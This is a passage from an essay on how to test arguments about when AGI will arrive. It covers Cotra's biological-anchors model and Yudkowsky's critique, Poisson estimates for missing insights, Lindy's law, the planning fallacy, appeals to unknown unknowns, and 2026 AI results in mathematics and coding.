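The last 10% covered the chance that no amount of computing would be enough with the ideas of 2020. At 2020 prices a dollar bought about $10^{17}$ operations, so $10^{33}$ would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed three trends would close the gap. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years. Spending on the largest project would reach a billion dollars in 2025 and then double every two years. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

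Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the brain's computation was irrelevant, because a machine would use computation so differently. He added that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, replied for the foundation in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI systems got steadily better as they used more power, and if machines had begun to see and recognise speech as their consumption approached the brain's. He thought computation did have roughly that relationship to ability. Progress since then has mostly supported his view. Alexander's review of February 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the progress since 2020 to larger amounts of computing, much as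 Cotra's model assumed.

Yudkowsky also objected to the estimate that algorithms improve only fast enough to halve the computation required every two to three years, and he tested it against an earlier date. If it were right, programmers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its computing power, which he found hard to believe. In a comment under the dialogue, Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, described a similar comparison for chess. A modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing the winner used, but almost no amount of extra computing would have been enough to bring the 1995 program up to the standard of 2015. Progress in algorithms therefore looks much larger when measured against the newest standard than against an old one.

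That difference mattered more than anything about brains. Cotra had taken her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a study of how much computation later image-recognition programs needed to match an old standard, a program from 2012. The amount had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, partly because she expected slower progress on a new and harder task. She also warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

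According to the 2026 review, algorithms became about 3 times as efficient each year, where she had expected about 1.3 times. Over ten years, that is a 59,000-fold gain instead of a 14-fold one. She also made smaller errors about hardware and spending, and in total, effective computing power (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. When John Crox put measured figures from the research group Epoch AI into a later version of the model, the resulting date for AGI was 2030.

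This would have been hard to spot by adjusting the model's inputs. When Alexander changed the weights, the economic growth rate, the spending limit, the hardware trend and the algorithm trend all at once in 2022, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. The forecast seemed robust partly because he had made algorithms improve faster and hardware improve more slowly, which shifted the median in opposite directions. He would have learned more by changing one number at a time, over the full range of uncertainty Cotra had acknowledged.

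Yudkowsky was right that 2052 was probably too late, but so far not for the reason he stressed. He expected researchers to find a fundamentally different approach. He also suspected that scaled-up versions of the existing one would level off not far beyond GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but they kept improving.

Karnofsky preferred to read the report as giving a soft upper bound, because by the time a developer can afford the brute-force route, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. An arrival in 2030 would be consistent with an upper bound of 2052. It would count against the report's median, though, and Cotra offered the figures as a rough central estimate, after weighing reasons they might be too late against reasons they might be too early.

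### The same date or the same distance

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imagined spokesman for Open Philanthropy says the method would also have pointed to around 2050 if applied in earlier years. Karnofsky's actual reply is more cautious about reruns, saying that in 1990 there was too little information for similar estimates to make much sense. The imagined claim still deserves an answer, because a method that gives the same date whenever it is applied is very different from one that always puts the event the same number of years away.

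| Year of the forecast | A method that always says "2050" | A method that always says "in 30 years" |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 60 years away | 30 years away (2020) |
| 2020 | 30 years away | 30 years away (2050) |
| 2040 | 10 years away | 30 years away (2070) |

The two methods give the same forecast in 2020, so nobody can tell from that forecast alone which method produced it. Yudkowsky's use of Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years ahead, has this problem. Cotra's forecast of 32 years fits the rule, but it would fit equally well if her method had predicted the same arrival date every year since 1990.

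A method that gives the same date in every rerun is an improvement, since it implies that less time is left each year, but this is weak evidence that the date is right. Any method that extends a steady trend to a fixed threshold will give the same date as long as the trend holds. The rerun therefore tests the trend but not the threshold. It also wouldn't reveal an error present in every run. If every run assumed that algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, the method could have kept giving 2050 for decades and been wrong each time.

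Rerunning Cotra's argument as of 1988 would also involve hindsight, because its thresholds are amounts of training computation, and few AI researchers then thought of a huge, separate training phase as a necessary part of building an AI. A fair rerun has to use the biological comparison that people were making at the time. Moravec's in 1988 gave 2010, Ray Kurzweil's in 2001 gave 2023, and Cotra's in 2020 gave 2052. Over those 32 years, the predicted date became 42 years later. Each method gives a shorter wait as time passes, but the wait did not shrink from one method to the next, because each new author replaced the threshold. Three forecasts prove little, but they do suggest rerunning the whole family of methods at earlier dates, as well as the latest version.

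The same test applies to Yudkowsky's own verdict on these forecasts, that people keep trying this and it has never worked. Someone could have said that just as accurately in any year before the first success. Christiano added that anyone who says a forecasting method has failed in the past should name the alternative and show that it did better. Karnofsky made that comparison for Moravec. He thought Moravec's date looked good compared with the usual alternative in 1988, which was to assume that human-level AI was nowhere near and ignore it.

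### Changing the history instead of the date

Armstrong and Sotala propose a related test, the counterfactual resiliency check. A model passes if it would still have held had world history gone slightly differently in any respect that the model leaves out. They report trying the test on Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which seemed to need little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. The economist Robin Hanson's model, which uses the dates of past economic revolutions to predict that another is due, did worse because it requires those dates to have been more or less inevitable. A historian who thinks that the Industrial Revolution depended on Protestantism, and that Protestantism was a fluke, cannot also accept Hanson's model.

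Suppose Otto Lilienthal had survived his crash in 1896 and made a powered flight in 1899. People could have argued in 1897 that nobody knew how to build an aeroplane, just as they could in our own 1901. If instead the Wrights had given up after their bad summer and nobody had flown until 1915, people could have kept making the argument until then. Holding up under such changes counts in favour of a model meant to describe a stable process. But a forecaster can't use an argument to judge whether an event is far off if the argument holds up equally well in histories where the event comes early and where it comes late.

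The check depends on judgements about history that nobody can test. Cotra's model took falling hardware prices as given without explaining them. Prices fell partly because people bought graphics chips for video games long before AI companies wanted them. Without video games, the price of computing might have fallen more slowly, or another market might have paid for much the same chips. Two people who disagree about that will disagree about how resilient her model is. Armstrong and Sotala therefore recommend the check for finding such disagreements and warn against using it to rule models out.

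## Test the claim that a conceptual breakthrough is still missing

People who say that AGI needs a breakthrough usually support this with a list of things that brains do and machines cannot. In 2021 Kokotajlo asked what the list would look like if AGI were only a few years away, and concluded that it would look about the same. Suppose a fairly simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain would be enough for AGI. Brains would still be full of intricate machinery, because evolution couldn't simply make them larger and give them more experience. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth even harder, and an animal with a childhood ten times longer would have far more chances to get eaten. Evolution instead added instincts and specialised parts, which reduce the size and experience a brain needs but are hard for people to understand or copy.

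Kokotajlo compares this with scepticism about flight in the late 1800s. A sceptic could have pointed out that birds flap, soar long distances without flapping, and steer without crashing, and that nobody understood how they did it. All of this was true, but people still built aeroplanes that flew. Kokotajlo even found a history of flapping aircraft that still listed the theory of flapping flight as an outstanding problem, which shows that some of these questions can stay open for a century after the event.

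To see what had mattered for flight, Kokotajlo had an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collect the power and weight of as many early engines as possible. The resulting graph shows power per unit of weight rising over time, with the first powered flight at about the point where engines matched bird muscle. He concluded that engines determined the decade in which powered flight was achieved, while ideas and experiments determined who achieved it first.

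Kokotajlo attached several caveats. Nanjajjar couldn't find figures for many engines. Much of the steam data uses the weight of a whole locomotive, and Kokotajlo guesses the engine was about half of that. The muscle figure comes from one species of bird, though he thinks an error of a factor of two would hardly change the result. He had also looked up the Wrights' engine before he commissioned the graph, so the match was only partly a prediction. He calls the case weak evidence about AI and would like to see a study of other machines that had an obvious model in nature.

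The idea missing from early attempts at powered flight was a way to control the machine, and Octave Chanute's figures help show how long its absence delayed flight. The engine that flew in 1903 weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower, and steam engines passed that mark sometime between 1886 and 1901. The missing idea, though a real obstacle, can therefore account for a delay of only 2 to 17 years.

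### Necessary, and slow to find

Kokotajlo also explains how to repair the argument. Someone who says that machines lack a property has to show that AGI needs it, and that researchers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power. His example is data efficiency, or how much a system learns from a given amount of experience.

The argument that a breakthrough is necessary is that a system that learns slowly can handle call-centre work or driving a lorry, where there are plenty of examples, but not jobs like running a company or designing a new chip. By the time it had enough experience of those, the world would have moved on, or its mistakes would have done too much damage. The argument that the breakthrough could take a long time is that if nobody can make small networks learn efficiently after decades of trying, another decade with large ones may not help. Larger networks do learn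 from less data, but if that trend continues, they might still learn less efficiently than humans even when they are several orders of magnitude larger. A brute-force search for a better design might have to be on the scale of evolution.

Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but didn't accept it. He had made up its factual claims as an illustration, and some of them seemed false to him. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly about energy efficiency or control in flight. That argument would have been wrong, because aeroplanes didn't need a bird's energy efficiency, and the control they did need wasn't that hard to find.

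Even so, the repaired argument is much better than the list because each half can be checked. For example, evidence that systems need less data over time would count against the second half, whereas no particular finding would weaken the claim that "the brain is mysterious".

### Grind and insight

The best general reason to take missing breakthroughs seriously comes from Armstrong and Sotala, who distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that comes from putting in money and hours, and people forecast it tolerably well. Video games, for instance, tend to come out late but rarely absurdly late, even though making them takes a lot of creative work. Insight is an unexpected idea that opens up a field, and people are bad at forecasting it. Forecasting is even harder for AI because nobody knows what the needed insights are.

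They use the distinction mostly against people who predict AI from computer speed. Anyone who treats AI as pure grind has to show that no new ideas are necessary, and many forecasters skip that step. They thought people had made that case for only a few plans, one of which was to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer.

If a project needs a missing insight, the forecast for it should be wider, but not necessarily later. Suppose engineers expect to finish a project in 2050, give or take five years, and then learn that it depends on an idea nobody has had. They should put more probability on 2080, but they may also have to put more on 2035, since somebody might have the idea next year and make half the planned work unnecessary. Armstrong and Sotala add that the wait would be easier to predict if any one of several insights could lead to AI, though they want good grounds for assuming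 so.

Ideas and computing power are also less separate than they sound. As Kokotajlo points out, people can use computing power to search for ideas, and more of it can make a problem easy enough for a cruder idea to work. Similarly, an aeroplane with engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight could have flown with a very simple design.

### What researchers thought was missing in 2025

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a 2025 dialogue between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both work on reducing the risks of AI. In it, Benson-Tilsen explains why he thinks ideas are still missing. He argues that a strong mind takes a large number of algorithmic ideas, and that evolution found them through a very rich search that tested each design by how well a whole mind grew out of it. He thinks humans have few such ideas, and he doesn't find those few impressive.

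Benson-Tilsen thinks the performance of AI systems is poor evidence that they already contain the rest. He says they did badly on new problems and needed far more data than people do, and that a person who knew everything a language model knows could do much more with it. In his view, they could not come up with ideas for themselves, whereas a child mostly works out what a chair is before learning the word. He was arguing only against confidence that AGI would arrive within about ten years. He understood Demski to give a 50% chance that a general AI that improves itself rapidly and without limit would exist by 2029.

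Demski accepted most of the observations but doubted that they pointed to anything fundamental. AI companies had changed their methods before, when the old ones reached a limit. A model that learns only from human writing can at best produce what people can write. From 2022, companies also trained models on human ratings, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. From 2024, they added problems that a computer can mark, and for those the limit no longer depended on a human judge.

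He also answered the point about data efficiency by citing the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers try to train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. By adjusting the design and training on the same text more times, they matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. This weakens the claim that nobody will find data-efficient methods for decades, but doesn't refute it. Demski himself rated GPT-2's writing at about middle-school level, and the jobs in Kokotajlo's example are much harder than writing at that level.

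Mateusz, who attended an earlier live discussion between the two, had compared Demski's position to a game of whack-a-mole. Someone names a shortcoming, Demski suggests a fix, and another shortcoming appears, so Demski should expect more that nobody has named. Demski replied that researchers can fail as often as they like and try again. He added that AI only needs to be capable enough to speed up its own development, after which it could help fix the remaining shortcomings. The first reply is a good reason to expect success eventually, but each retry takes time, so the date still depends on how many shortcomings there are and how long each takes to fix.

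Another prominent candidate was continual learning, a system's ability to keep learning from what happens after its release. Readers commenting on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 disagreed about it. One defended an argument by the researcher Steven Byrnes that a system trained by imitation can't be turned into a continual learner, because a continual learner has to learn that way from the start. Another replied that models do keep learning until the company freezes them for release, and suspected that the obstacle was cost rather than knowledge. A company that trains a new model every couple of months has little reason to let the old one keep learning. A third thought continual learning would be useless unless the system could learn from few examples, since nobody will show an assistant how to do a task 500 times.

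None of them settled it, but the disagreement limits how useful the argument is in a forecast. If informed people can't agree whether something already exists in a crude form, they are unlikely to agree on when it has fully arrived. "We still lack continual learning" may therefore keep sounding right until very late.

Some sceptics add that even a new approach discovered tomorrow would take many years to turn into AGI. By Demski's rough scale, OpenAI's GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil in June 2018, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus performed at about graduate-school level in March 2024. A new approach could therefore go from obscure to highly capable in under six years, and it would start with far more computing power than was available in 2018. But Claude 3 Opus was not AGI, so the example doesn't show how long it would take to get from a first paper to AGI.

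### Counting the insights

"How many?" is the most useful question to ask someone who says that insights are missing. Suppose insights arrive at random at an average rate of one every five years, and AGI needs $k$ more. The number that arrive in $t$ years follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent random events, and the chance of having all $k$ by then is

$$P = 1 - e^{-t/5}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{(t/5)^i}{i!}.$$

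The chance of AGI within five years is then 63% if it needs one more insight, 26% if it needs two, 8% if three and 2% if four. If turning the last insight into a working system takes another two years, the first three figures fall to 45%, 12% and 2%.

The claim that "at least one" breakthrough is missing rules out only five-year forecasts above 63%. A forecaster who was at 15% has no reason to go lower because of it. If the person making the claim says that three are missing and can name them, the assumed rate gives 8%, and the forecaster has a reason to consider a lower forecast.

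The assumed rate of insights matters as much as the number still needed. Doubling the rate to two every five years changes the original figures to 86%, 59% and 32%. One every five years is a reasonable starting point for recent AI. Astral Codex Ten's list of landmarks on the way to modern language models has deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind them) in 2017, training on human ratings in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024, an average gap of a little under five years. Before 2010, however, the list has only neural networks in the 1950s and the multi-layer version in 1967. It is also unclear whether the remaining insights would be the same size as those on the list.

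Counting the missing insights also makes the claim testable, because a discovery should change the forecast. Someone who is sure that AGI needs exactly three more insights should raise their forecast from 8% to 26% after the first and to 63% after the second. Hardly anyone is that sure, and uncertainty about the number can make the update much smaller or even reverse it.

The table gives the chance of AGI within the next five years for four forecasters who all assume one insight every five years. The first thinks AGI needs exactly three insights. The second thinks any number from one to five is equally likely. The third gives each new insight a one-in-three chance of being the last one needed, however many have come before. The fourth starts with an even chance that the next insight is the last one needed, lowers it to one in three after one insight fails to produce AGI, then to one in four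 after a second failure, and so on.

| Insights found so far, without AGI | Exactly three | One to five | Always one in three | Falling chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 20% | 28% | 37% |
| One | 26% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Two | 63% | 33% | 28% | 21% |

A discovery that doesn't lead to AGI leaves one fewer insight to find, but it also rules out the possibility that only one was needed. For the forecaster in the "always one in three" column, these two effects cancel exactly, so each new insight has the same chance of being the last one needed, as with rolls of the die. For the last forecaster, the second effect is larger, so each such discovery raises the number of insights still expected, much as a long wait raises the expected remaining wait under Lindy's law.

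A sceptic who said in 2015 that AI needed better language understanding, and now says it needs continual learning, may have believed all along that a large and uncertain number of pieces were missing. In that case she hasn't moved the goalposts. But if finding one of those pieces wouldn't raise her forecast, she can't also treat learning that another is missing as strong evidence that AGI is far away, since she already expected there to be more.

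### Lindy's law and the next paradigm

In a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to estimate how long the missing breakthrough might take. He granted the sceptics, for the sake of argument, that language models can never become AGI and that AGI will require a new paradigm, meaning a change of method as large as the transformer or deep learning. Nine years had passed since the transformer and sixteen since deep learning, so Lindy's law gives a one-in-four chance of the next such change within about three to five years.

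The forecast depends mostly on the starting date. If training on automatically marked problems counts as a paradigm, the last one arrived in 2024, and the formula gives a one-in-four chance of another within eight months. If AGI needs something as basic as the multi-layer network of 1967, the chance takes about twenty years to reach one in four. Alexander chose his dates to fit the views of actual critics. Yann LeCun thinks researchers went wrong with language models but may reach AGI within deep learning, and Gary Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else. That is a fair way to choose, but other sceptics would pick different dates.

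The rule can also be tested at past dates using Alexander's list. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer network, it would have given a 25% chance of another landmark within three years, the same chance it gave in 2026 for a successor to the transformer. The next landmark on the list came 34 years later. In 2009, after a wait of 42 years, the rule would have given about a 2% chance of a landmark within a year, and deep learning arrived in 2010. Neither miss is a serious failure, since the formula makes wide forecasts, but they do show how little information it contains about any particular field.

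He thinks the formula's dates are, if anything, too late, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI can increasingly help them. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to time, Ord's version of the formula gives a 44% chance of a successor to the transformer within three years, instead of 25%. But researchers may already have found the easiest ideas. Alexander answers that growth in the number of researchers usually offsets this and keeps the time between advances about constant. If so, the recent growth makes the dates earlier only to the extent that it is faster than usual.

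The bigger gap is between a new paradigm and AGI. If there is an even chance that the next paradigm is the last one needed, a 25% chance of a new paradigm becomes a 12 or 13% chance of AGI, before allowing any time for development. Alexander expects development to be quick, because companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and they now have the computers. He also thinks they already have proposals for new paradigms and would try them within months if progress stalled. The search would then mean working through a short list of candidates, rather than waiting for a discovery that is equally likely every year. This is plausible, but he gives no examples of the proposals, and an idea that runs badly on today's chips would need its own period of scaling.

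His main point still holds. Someone who believes that language models are a dead end and accepts every discount above still has no grounds for placing AGI in the indefinite future, because the discounts leave a forecast of several per cent within five years.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a cleaner test because a conjecture is an exact statement of what is missing. Even so, the wait for a proof varies widely. Kepler's conjecture about stacking spheres took 387 years to prove, Fermat's last theorem 357, the four-colour theorem 124 and the Poincaré conjecture about 99. These are all famous problems that were solved, so including unsolved ones would suggest longer waits.

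It is also hard to predict which problem will be solved first. Around 1920 David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of his day, reportedly told an audience that he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He said the youngest people in the room might live to see Fermat's last theorem proved, but none of them would see a proof that $2^{\sqrt 2}$ is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. That proof came about ten years later, followed by proofs of Fermat's last theorem in 1994 and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, the reverse of the order he predicted.

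Armstrong and Sotala chose the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody could estimate. The points where a certain function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis is that all the relevant ones lie on a single line.

On 10 August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of its model Claude had made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Anthropic wrote that it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, agreed, and told Scientific American that even on a very optimistic view there was "no pathway for any of these approaches" to the real problem. The magazine's article, *No,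 Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, added that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician who had helped examine the August result, released the proof on 20 November, 102 days after Anthropic's announcement. It was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

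Maynard and Anthropic made claims about methods, not dates, and those claims may have been entirely right. But a reader in August who took "these techniques won't get there" to mean "the proof is far off" would have made the mistake this test is meant to catch. Known techniques nearly always fall short of an open problem until somebody finds one that works. A forecaster who used only the problem's age would have done no better, because after 167 years Lindy's formula gives about a 3% chance of a proof within five years and 0.2% within 102 days.

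Other evidence did change beforehand. In 2025 Demski complained that when he asked a language model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually hid a basic logical error, and that newer versions only made the error harder to spot. By August 2026 Claude had produced a new result that Maynard called "a genuinely interesting mathematical contribution". On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and, like the Riemann hypothesis, carried a million-dollar prize. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) called it "an incredible accomplishment" the next day. In October OpenAI released 377 more results, most of them from a single prompt. None of this indicated that the Riemann hypothesis in particular would soon be resolved, but it gave anyone following it good reason to raise their hazard rate for hard problems in general.

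It is hard to say how much of the proof came from insight and how much from grind. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought the argument drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. That sounds like grind on an unheard-of scale. But *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which he was looking for a setting where two ideas might work together and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on.

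The August result had a similar history. Claude first tried 650 ideas without success. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks, and found that it could combine several existing lines of research. Maynard thought the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that this seemed to be one. In both cases, a search using a great deal of cheap labour produced something mathematicians recognise as an insight. When labour can produce insights, the need for one becomes a weaker reason to forecast a late date, because people can measure and forecast the supply of labour.

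The Riemann proof is limited evidence about AI. Armstrong and Sotala's other example, P versus NP, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. That question was still open when the Riemann proof appeared, although both problems had seemed to be missing an idea in August. Citing only the problem that was solved would repeat the mistake of collecting only embarrassing forecasts. AI research also gives slower and less certain feedback than mathematics. A program can check a proof line by line, whereas finding out whether a new way of training AI works may take months and a great deal of expensive computing. Alpöge also knew precisely what he had to prove, and AI researchers have no equally precise statement of what would count as AGI.

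By the autumn of 2026, language models could find new mathematics, an ability that people had often listed as missing. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann proof, which overshadowed it. Anyone who had counted new mathematics as one of three abilities AI still needed to reach AGI should have raised their forecast. If people had only used it as an example, they should say which missing ability has replaced it and how many more there are.

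### Coding agents arrived without the missing pieces

Something similar had already happened in programming. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin recalled that by October 2025 a series of interviews had spread the view that AI couldn't do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, learned continually, grew up the way animals do or underwent some other major change of design. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to take another decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. By then, tens of thousands of programmers had found that they could hand whole projects to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

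Wiblin pointed out that there had been "literally no progress as far as I could tell" on any of the supposed blockers. The best explanation he had found was that companies used more data and computing power, with a lot of training on automatically marked problems, until models made few enough mistakes at each step to get through a long task. A small improvement per step can make an unreliable agent useful without any new idea. Suppose a task has 200 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that fails at 1% of steps will finish 13% of the time, while one that fails at 0.2% of steps will finish 67% of the time.

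Solving the blockers was therefore unnecessary for building useful coding agents. Whether AGI requires solving them is a separate question, which Wiblin treats carefully. Programming is probably what AI does best, because computers can check whether code works and companies had made programming their top priority. The tasks that the evaluator METR uses to test models are also cleaner than most work. METR's rule of thumb is that a model that succeeds at half of a set of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Models still struggled in the messier experiments of mid-2026, which included managing a real café and a shop.

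A defender of the blockers can fairly say that this is to be expected, since someone who comes fresh to a tidy piece of software and finishes within a day needs to learn continually far less than someone who runs a café for a year. Yet many of the people who named these blockers had said that AI needed the missing capabilities to do significant jobs at all, and they were wrong about that. Their judgement that AGI needs those capabilities deserves less weight than it had in October 2025.

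How far useful coding agents should lower a forecaster's confidence that a breakthrough is missing depends on how surprising they were. One forecaster was 70% sure that AGI needs continual learning. She thinks useful coding agents had a 50% chance of arriving without it if she is right, and an 80% chance if she is wrong. Their arrival should lower her confidence to 59%. A system that managed a café competently for a year without ever updating itself would be much more surprising if she is right, and should lower her confidence a good deal further.

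## Test appeals to unknown unknowns

The careful version of an appeal to unknown unknowns is that large undertakings run into obstacles nobody could have listed beforehand, that this one will too, and that the event is therefore later than it looks. Unlike someone who says that AGI lacks continual learning, a person who argues this way hasn't named a specific obstacle that other people can check.

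The premise that there are unknown unknowns is true of nearly everything and, as with flight, stays true until after the event, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. It can still justify correcting a forecast that made no allowance for surprises, but only if surprises mostly cause delay.

### A wider forecast and a later one

Ignorance by itself widens a forecast. Suppose a forecaster's median for some technology is 20 years, and her 80% range is 10 to 40 years, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one. She decides she has been overconfident and doubles the factor on each side from 2 to 4, which widens the range to 5 to 80 years. The table uses a bell curve for the logarithm of the waiting time.

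| Forecast | Median | 80% range | Chance within 5 years | Chance of more than 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 years | 10–40 years | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wider | 20 years | 5–80 years | 10% | 10% |
| Wider, with the median doubled | 40 years | 10–160 years | 3% | 26% |

Widening the range makes an arrival within five years about twenty times as likely. Even if the forecaster also expects surprises to double the wait, the five-year chance is still about five times the original. People who appeal to unknown unknowns usually want to reassure others about the next few years, but for a forecast like hers the appeal has the opposite effect.

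An appeal to unknown unknowns can reassure someone who expects the event very soon. A forecaster with a median of three years and an equally narrow range gives an 83% chance of arrival within five years. If she widens the range in the same way, that chance falls to 68%.

### Projects with a plan usually run late

The case for moving the median later comes mostly from the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. Their average estimate was only 49 days even when they were asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could.

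Large construction projects have a similar record. In *Should We Build More Large Dams?* (2014), Atif Ansar, Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared plans with results for 245 dams built between 1934 and 2007. Eight in ten finished late. On average, the dams cost almost twice as much as planned and took 44% longer.

These are good reasons to distrust a schedule made by adding up the known tasks, and they also indicate roughly how much to correct it. If such a schedule implies a median of ten years, correcting for the overruns seen in the dams would move it to about 14 years, and correcting for those in the theses would move it to about 16. Neither study supports moving it to fifty. At a constant hazard rate, these corrections would lower the chance of arrival within five years from 29% to about 20%.

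The correction also applies only once, and only to forecasts that would otherwise be too early. A base rate taken from how long past inventions took already includes the delays caused by surprises. Most people who forecast AGI are forecasting other people's work, and Buehler and his colleagues found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. The bias also disappeared when the researchers had students connect their predictions to their past experience.

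### Surprises in research can be shortcuts

A dam builder knows the design works and has a list of what remains to be done. Almost anything unexpected adds to the list, and builders hardly ever discover, halfway through, a way to hold back the river with a tenth of the concrete.

Discoveries of that kind do happen in research. Leo Szilard had searched unsuccessfully for years for an element that could sustain a chain reaction when Hahn and Strassmann, who weren't looking for a source of power, split uranium. Their discovery was an unknown unknown that made the event come sooner.

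In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky gives a general reason to expect shortcuts. Knowledge is rarely lost, and researchers look for the route that needs the least computation, so an estimate based on the only known route to AGI will probably turn out too high. His example is an estimate, from before modern deep learning, that it would take $10^{43}$ operations to rerun evolution on a computer. Methods for training neural networks later made that amount of computation look absurdly high.

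But people can say "somebody will find a shortcut" equally well at any date. The dialogue's imagined Open Philanthropy spokesman points out that the same reasoning, applied in 1988, would have put AGI before Moravec's date of 2010. Yudkowsky concedes that this has some force. As a teenager he had aimed for AGI in 2005, and he now moves his dates a little later because he has noticed that events take longer than he expects. This is a reasonable way to account for unknown unknowns, since he bases the adjustment on the direction of his own past errors.

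Whether surprises delay an event or bring it forward seems to depend on the field, and this has been measured much less well for discoveries than for dams. Fusion power has run decades later than Bhabha predicted, but recent surprises in AI have mostly shortened timelines. The average forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over a five-year period, according to *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by Toby Ord for the research group Forethought. AI forecasters who add years for the unexpected should at least explain why the next surprises will differ from the recent ones.

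### Humbali and the direction of humility

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an invented character named Humbali believes that more humility must mean a later date. Humbali notices that Yudkowsky expects AGI well before 2050, while Open Philanthropy's forecast is centred on 2050 and more spread out. The second forecast has higher entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Humbali argues that, to whatever extent Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should move his forecast toward 2050.

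Yudkowsky replies that the same argument would justify a much later forecast. Humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so by Lindy's law someone could put the median another 50,000 years away. That forecast is far more spread out than Humbali's, yet it implies about a 98% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years, which Humbali admits would be overconfident. Humbali then insists that a median about thirty years away reflects as much uncertainty as anyone can reasonably have, but gives no reason why everyone should fall back on that forecast.

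If a forecaster stops trusting one of her arguments, she should go back to what she believed before she heard it. Her forecast then gets later if the argument had persuaded her that AGI was near, and earlier if it had persuaded her that AGI was far off. From "you might be wrong" alone, she can't tell which argument to doubt, so she can't tell which way to move her forecast. As Yudkowsky says, the warning also sounds just as forceful after someone has corrected for it as before.

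Several readers thought Humbali was too easy a target. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Aryeh Englander defended a more sensible version of Humbali's view. Englander argued that everyone in the debate has read the same arguments and still disagrees, so an outsider has little reason to trust her own reading of them over theirs. Judging how much the participants know may sometimes be the best she can do.

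That is a good argument for giving weight to other people's forecasts, but whether her own forecast then rises or falls depends on what those people believe. Suppose she gives AGI a 40% chance within ten years, and three people she trusts as much as herself average 20%. Weighting all four forecasts equally lowers hers to 25%. If the three had averaged 70%, the same weighting would have raised it to about 63%.

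### The safe uncertainty fallacy

People sometimes conclude, without making a forecast, that things will be fine because nobody knows what will happen. Scott Alexander named this the safe uncertainty fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). He thought people had applied it to AI timelines for years, treating "we have no idea when" as if it meant "not soon".

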